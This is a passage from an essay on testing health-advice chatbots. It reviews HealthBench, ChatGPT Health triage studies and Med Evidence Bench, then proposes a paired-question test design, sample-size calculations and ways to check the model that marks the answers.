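But steering by a chatbot reaches millions of people at once, and Basu's results suggest its direction may depend on which company trained the model. Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician also believed she was steering patients towards what was best for them. Patients needed to know the risk because, as the obstetrician correctly predicted, knowing it would lead them to choose a caesarean.

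Deferring to an adult's own choices is therefore the better default, but the chatbot should never defer on facts. If a user refuses cancer treatment because she values her remaining time at home, the chatbot should state the recommendation once and then help her plan. But if she refuses because she thinks the treatment makes the cancer spread, the chatbot should correct that belief every time it comes up.

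## Testing whether the chatbot keeps to the rules

Nobody has tested most of the procedures proposed so far, and a rule that works with one model may fail with another. A developer therefore has to measure how often the chatbot follows its rules. Existing tests of health chatbots offer methods for doing this and show some ways the results can be misread.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known of these tests, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, some from language models and some from people trying to find models' weaknesses. Each ends with a message for the tested model to answer. A group of 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

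Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explains. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the total for those criteria divided by the maximum possible score, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Here is an invented rubric for a 78-year-old who asks about statins:

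| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the Task Force found too little evidence in 2022 | 8 | Yes |
| Mentions the STAREE trial | 7 | No |
| Asks about other medicines | 5 | Yes |
| Promises that the drug will prevent a heart attack | −6 | Yes |

The answer scores 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 points out of a possible 20, or 0.35. Without the false promise, it would have scored 0.65. If the answer also gave the wrong grade for people under 76, its score would not change, because no criterion covers that mistake.

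One of HealthBench's seven themes is uncertainty. The chatbot should ask for more information when that could clear up the doubt, admit the doubt when current medical knowledge can't resolve it, and answer plainly when there is little doubt. This theme would catch a chatbot that hedges about everything, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot distinguishes moderate from low certainty, or a strong recommendation from a conditional one.

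OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marking agreed with physicians' marking about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is reassuring, but when physicians disagree about an answer, the answer's score partly depends on which of them the model agrees with.

Scores reported by OpenAI rose quickly at first, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. On a harder subset of the conversations, the same three models scored 0%, 7.9% and 31.6%. When OpenAI counted only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, seven of its models scored between 83% and 93%. A company could therefore make the same model look very good or very bad by choosing which subset to quote.

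In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A short, correct answer loses points for everything it leaves out, so the physicians' score doesn't mean they were wrong more than half the time.

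Scores on this test now usually include an adjustment for length. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 in July 2026 and warned that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their scores differently. Newer models have come out since, so a developer should look for scores from the exact model it plans to use.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Outside researchers tested OpenAI's consumer health product within days of its launch in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. Three physicians used guidelines to decide how urgently the patient in each of the 60 cases needed care, on a scale from monitoring at home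 to going to an emergency department. In half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, producing 960 answers. The conditions combined the patient's race and sex, a falsely reassuring or alarming comment (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious), and an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance.

Among cases with a single correct level of care, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent. In 33 of 64 answers (52%) for emergency patients, it told them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 answers (65%) for people who could stay at home, it recommended too much care, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. It was right 93% of the time for patients who needed an appointment within weeks.

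Only the comments had a statistically significant effect, and only in cases with two acceptable levels. With the comments, the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers, up from 3.3%, and nearly all of the shifted answers were still acceptable. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule out meaningful differences.

The researchers also checked when the product displayed a banner with a suicide crisis line. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms and in none of the 16 when he added normal blood test results. His risk was the same in both versions. A tester who tried only the first version would have concluded that the safeguard worked reliably.

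An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also said it had built the product for multi-turn conversations, that few people had access at the time and that its safety work was continuing, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

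The journal's reviewers raised related doubts in the review file published with Ramaswamy's paper. One noted that the emergencies covered only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, and that asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In an extra test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. The reviewer also argued that the 960 answers should not count as 960 separate tests, because most of the factors the study varied hardly changed the output.

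Another criticism concerns the prompt, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't allow it to wait for answers to questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original 60 cases to six other models in four formats. The share of answers that recommended too little urgency in the four emergency cases varied widely:

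| Format | Too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter required | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
| Message in a patient's words, one letter required | 21% |

When the models answered patient-style messages freely, the markers classed every apparent miss as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient without blood tests, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. That is arguably good advice, but the markers had to score only the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, as a patient who reads only as far as "be seen today" might also do.

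This retest doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't use the product in their region and ran each case under only one of the 16 conditions. In the original study, ChatGPT Health told the diabetic patient with blood test results to wait for a doctor's appointment in 5 of 16 answers, although ketoacidosis is always an emergency. The 52% figure is still a poor estimate of how often chatbots generally miss emergencies, because it comes from two illnesses and one format.

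More recent models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the results don't measure progress since then.

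### When real people ask the questions

All of these tests used prepared messages. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of an illness, imagined having it, and decided what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

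| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot chose the right care no more often than the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations. They often missed it because the user had left something out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked important information. Users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions users finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

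Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human users didn't predict these problems. Some models scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded in the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to how real people did in the same scenarios.

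The models date from 2024 and the participants weren't ill, so the gap may differ for newer models and real patients. But the same two losses could defeat a rule about evidence. Suppose a tester writes, "I'm 52, I have high blood pressure and my ten-year risk is 8%. Should I take a statin?" The chatbot finds the C grade, offers the options and passes. A real user is more likely to write, "My mum had a heart attack, should I be on statins?" The chatbot can't find the right grade unless it asks for the missing facts. Even if it asks and answers correctly, the user may still think the Task Force says to take the drug.

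### Tracing scores to evidence, and reporting them

Zhao and colleagues, whose rubrics link each medical claim to a passage in a dated source, published results for ten models in November 2026. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, has three levels:

| Level | Items | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about guidelines | 319 | 97.5% to 99.7% |
| Short cases that include every fact needed | 852 | 29.2% to 65.8% |
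| Full laboratory reports with no question about a specific problem | 365 | 18.2% to 44.7% |

On the laboratory reports, models earned 77% of the points for noticing the relevant information, but only about 16% for citing the evidence that applied and 16% for recommending the right next step. An answer with a serious safety error got no points, whereas in HealthBench good advice elsewhere in the answer can make up for such an error.

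The low scores partly reflect the marking. The rubric deducted points for missing sources, most of them Chinese guidelines, although the prompts asked models to interpret the case and didn't ask for sources. The team also didn't test physicians, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Still, the contrast between levels suggests that a quiz may not be enough to test evidence rules, because a chatbot may correctly state what a guideline recommends but not apply it when a patient's details call for it.

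The test's main contribution is letting critics trace a lost point to the guideline sentence that justified it. If the guideline was out of date or didn't apply to the patient, they can show that the marking was wrong.

Many studies of chatbots that give health advice also leave out details that readers need. In 2025, an international group published the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist of what these studies should report. Its 12 items cover details such as the exact model, the prompts, how researchers put their questions, how they defined a good answer and how they chose the sample size.

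A study can follow CHART fully and still be badly designed, but other people can then find the flaw. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their prompts and answers, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues could repeat the test and change one feature at a time. A company can also use the checklist for its internal tests, and should add the system prompt and the edition of its guideline records.

### A test for evidence rules

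None of these tests was built to show whether a chatbot changes its behaviour when a grade changes. The five-part design proposed below would do that.

**Paired questions.** The tester invents a drug for migraine, so that the model can't rely on memory, and puts a record for it in the chatbot's collection. The user's question and the size of the benefit stay the same, while the tester changes one field of the record at a time:

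| Record | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| Strong recommendation, high certainty | Recommend the drug and say that it "reduces" migraines |
| Conditional recommendation, high certainty | Offer options and say that it "reduces" migraines |
| Conditional recommendation, low certainty | Offer options and say that it "may reduce" migraines |

The chatbot should change only the action between the first and second rows, and only the wording about the effect between the second and third. It passes a pair only if both answers are right. A chatbot that always offers options and says "may" would answer the third row correctly but fail both pairs.

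Other pairs should differ only in a detail that doesn't matter, such as a normal blood test, and the advice should stay the same. These pairs could catch failures like the missing crisis banner. The tester also needs pairs about real treatments, such as statins for a patient aged 74 and one aged 77, to check that the chatbot finds the right record.

People with different levels of education write each question in their own words. Some versions should leave out a fact needed to apply the rule, such as age. The tester prepares the answer in advance, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, so that the chatbot can continue if it asks for the missing fact.

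**Users who push back.** This test has three versions, and in each the user objects three times after the chatbot's first answer. In the first version, the objections add nothing new, so the substance of the answer should stay the same. In the second, they add a preference. In the third, they add a fact, such as a previous heart attack, that calls for a different recommendation. Without the third version, a chatbot that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

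**Different countries.** Three 42-year-old women ask about mammograms, one from Ohio, one from Ontario and one who doesn't give her location. The chatbot should give the first two their own country's advice first. It should ask the third where she lives or make clear whose advice it is giving.

Members of the public talk to the chatbot about a scenario and then say, without looking back, what it advised and how sure researchers are about the benefit. If 70 of 100 people get both right, the share of the public who would do so is probably between about 60% and 80%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem with the wording.

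The mix of questions affects how well a chatbot scores. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to an emergency department would have been right half the time. A test of evidence rules needs enough questions about strong recommendations, conditional recommendations and gaps in the evidence that no single style of answer scores well. The company should also keep some questions from the people who write the rules, because they could otherwise adjust the chatbot to fit the test.

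### How many trials are enough

Suppose the chatbot breaks no rules in 300 trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is:

- (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, but a rate of about 1% is still possible. With a million conversations a week, that would mean 10,000 failures a week. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, so showing that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 clean trials.

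This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester writes 30 questions and asks each one ten times, the answers to any one question will tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

- effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of times the tester asks each question, and *r* measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, the 300 trials count as 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55, independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as about 5% even if the test finds no failures. If *r* is 1, they count as only 30, and the rate could be almost 10%. The tester can't estimate *r* from a test with no failures, and has to use an earlier test that had some.

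Testing new questions is therefore more useful than repeating old ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues' 64 emergency answers came from only four cases, so they provide much less evidence than 64 separate tests would. Repeating a question is still the only way to find out whether the chatbot answers it consistently.

A developer comparing two versions of a rule should put the same questions to both. Suppose the old version fails 18 of 300 questions and the new one fails 9. If each version got different questions, the gap could easily be due to chance. But suppose they got the same questions, and both versions failed 6, the old version alone failed 12, and the new one alone failed 3. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the new rule is probably better.

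Before the test, the company should decide how many failures it will accept, with a separate limit for each kind, because a single average wouldn't show which kinds occurred. It might accept a missing date in 5% of answers, but not telling 5% of people with chest pain to wait.

### Checking the model that marks the answers

Thousands of trials are too many for clinicians to mark, so most testers use a model to do it. They then need to know how often the model is wrong, and its rate of agreement with clinicians can mislead them. Suppose clinicians judge that 50 of 1,000 answers break a rule. The model catches 40 of these and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950. It agrees with the clinicians on 97% of answers, but a model that passed every answer would agree on 95%.

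Two other figures are more useful: the share of failures that the marker catches (80%) and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags (2%). The tester can use them to correct the result. The marker flagged 59 answers, or 5.9%:

- true failure rate = (5.9% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 5%

A test with no flagged failures is also weaker evidence if the marker misses some. If the marker catches only 80% of failures, 300 trials with none flagged are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.25%, instead of 1%.

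To measure these shares, at least two clinicians should mark a sample without seeing the model's marks or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements. The sample may contain too few real failures, so the tester can plant some in good answers, for example by changing "may reduce" to "reduces", a change that a marker can easily overlook.

Zhao and colleagues checked their marker against three physicians on 1,296 judgements. It agreed with the majority view on 94.5% of them, slightly more often than individual physicians agreed with their colleagues. However, the physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which is what a test of evidence rules has to measure. Narrow criteria help because people are less likely to disagree about whether an answer "names the Task Force and the year" than about whether it "uses the evidence appropriately".

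The tester should also keep what the chatbot recommended separate from what it should have recommended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review 15 difficult answers. For every answer, the physician agreed with at least one of the two model markers about what it literally recommended, but the physician's own choice of care fell within the official answer key for only six. Most of the apparent marking errors were disagreements with the key.

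Long answers can get higher marks than they deserve. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter and longer replies, and scores rose by almost six percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. A tester can pad some correct answers with irrelevant text and check that their marks don't rise. Using a marking model from a different company than the chatbot's is also safer, since a model may favour answers that resemble its own. HealthBench used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to mark OpenAI's models.

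### Signs of each failure

A pass rate shows how often the chatbot fails, but the developer also needs to know why. Different faults leave different patterns in the results:

| Fault | Sign in the results |
|---|---|
| The chatbot ignores the grade | Both questions in a pair get the same answer |
| It hedges about everything | "May" and "probably" are as common with high certainty as with low |
| It finds the wrong record | Answers improve when the tester puts the right record in the prompt |
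| It relies on memory | It passes with real grades but fails when the tester changes the record |
| It is sensitive to wording | New versions of the same question get different recommendations |
| It gives in to pressure | The recommendation or the certainty changes after an objection with no new facts |
| It is too rigid | The advice stays the same after the user mentions an important new fact |
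| It assumes one country | The woman in Ontario hears US advice first |
| It explains badly | The marker passes the answer, but users can't say what it advised |
| The marker is at fault | Clinicians reverse its marks, mostly in one direction |

These patterns need different repairs. If the chatbot finds the wrong record, the developer should fix the search, because rewriting the rule won't help. If users can't say what a correct answer advised, the answer may be too long or may give the recommendation too late.

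The developer should rerun the full test whenever the model, the system prompt or the search tool changes, and rerun the affected questions whenever an editor updates a record. The developer should also turn each new failure that users report into a question for the next round, and pair it with a similar question that needs the opposite answer. Without the second question, a fix for overconfidence could make the chatbot too hesitant, and the developer wouldn't see this in the test results.
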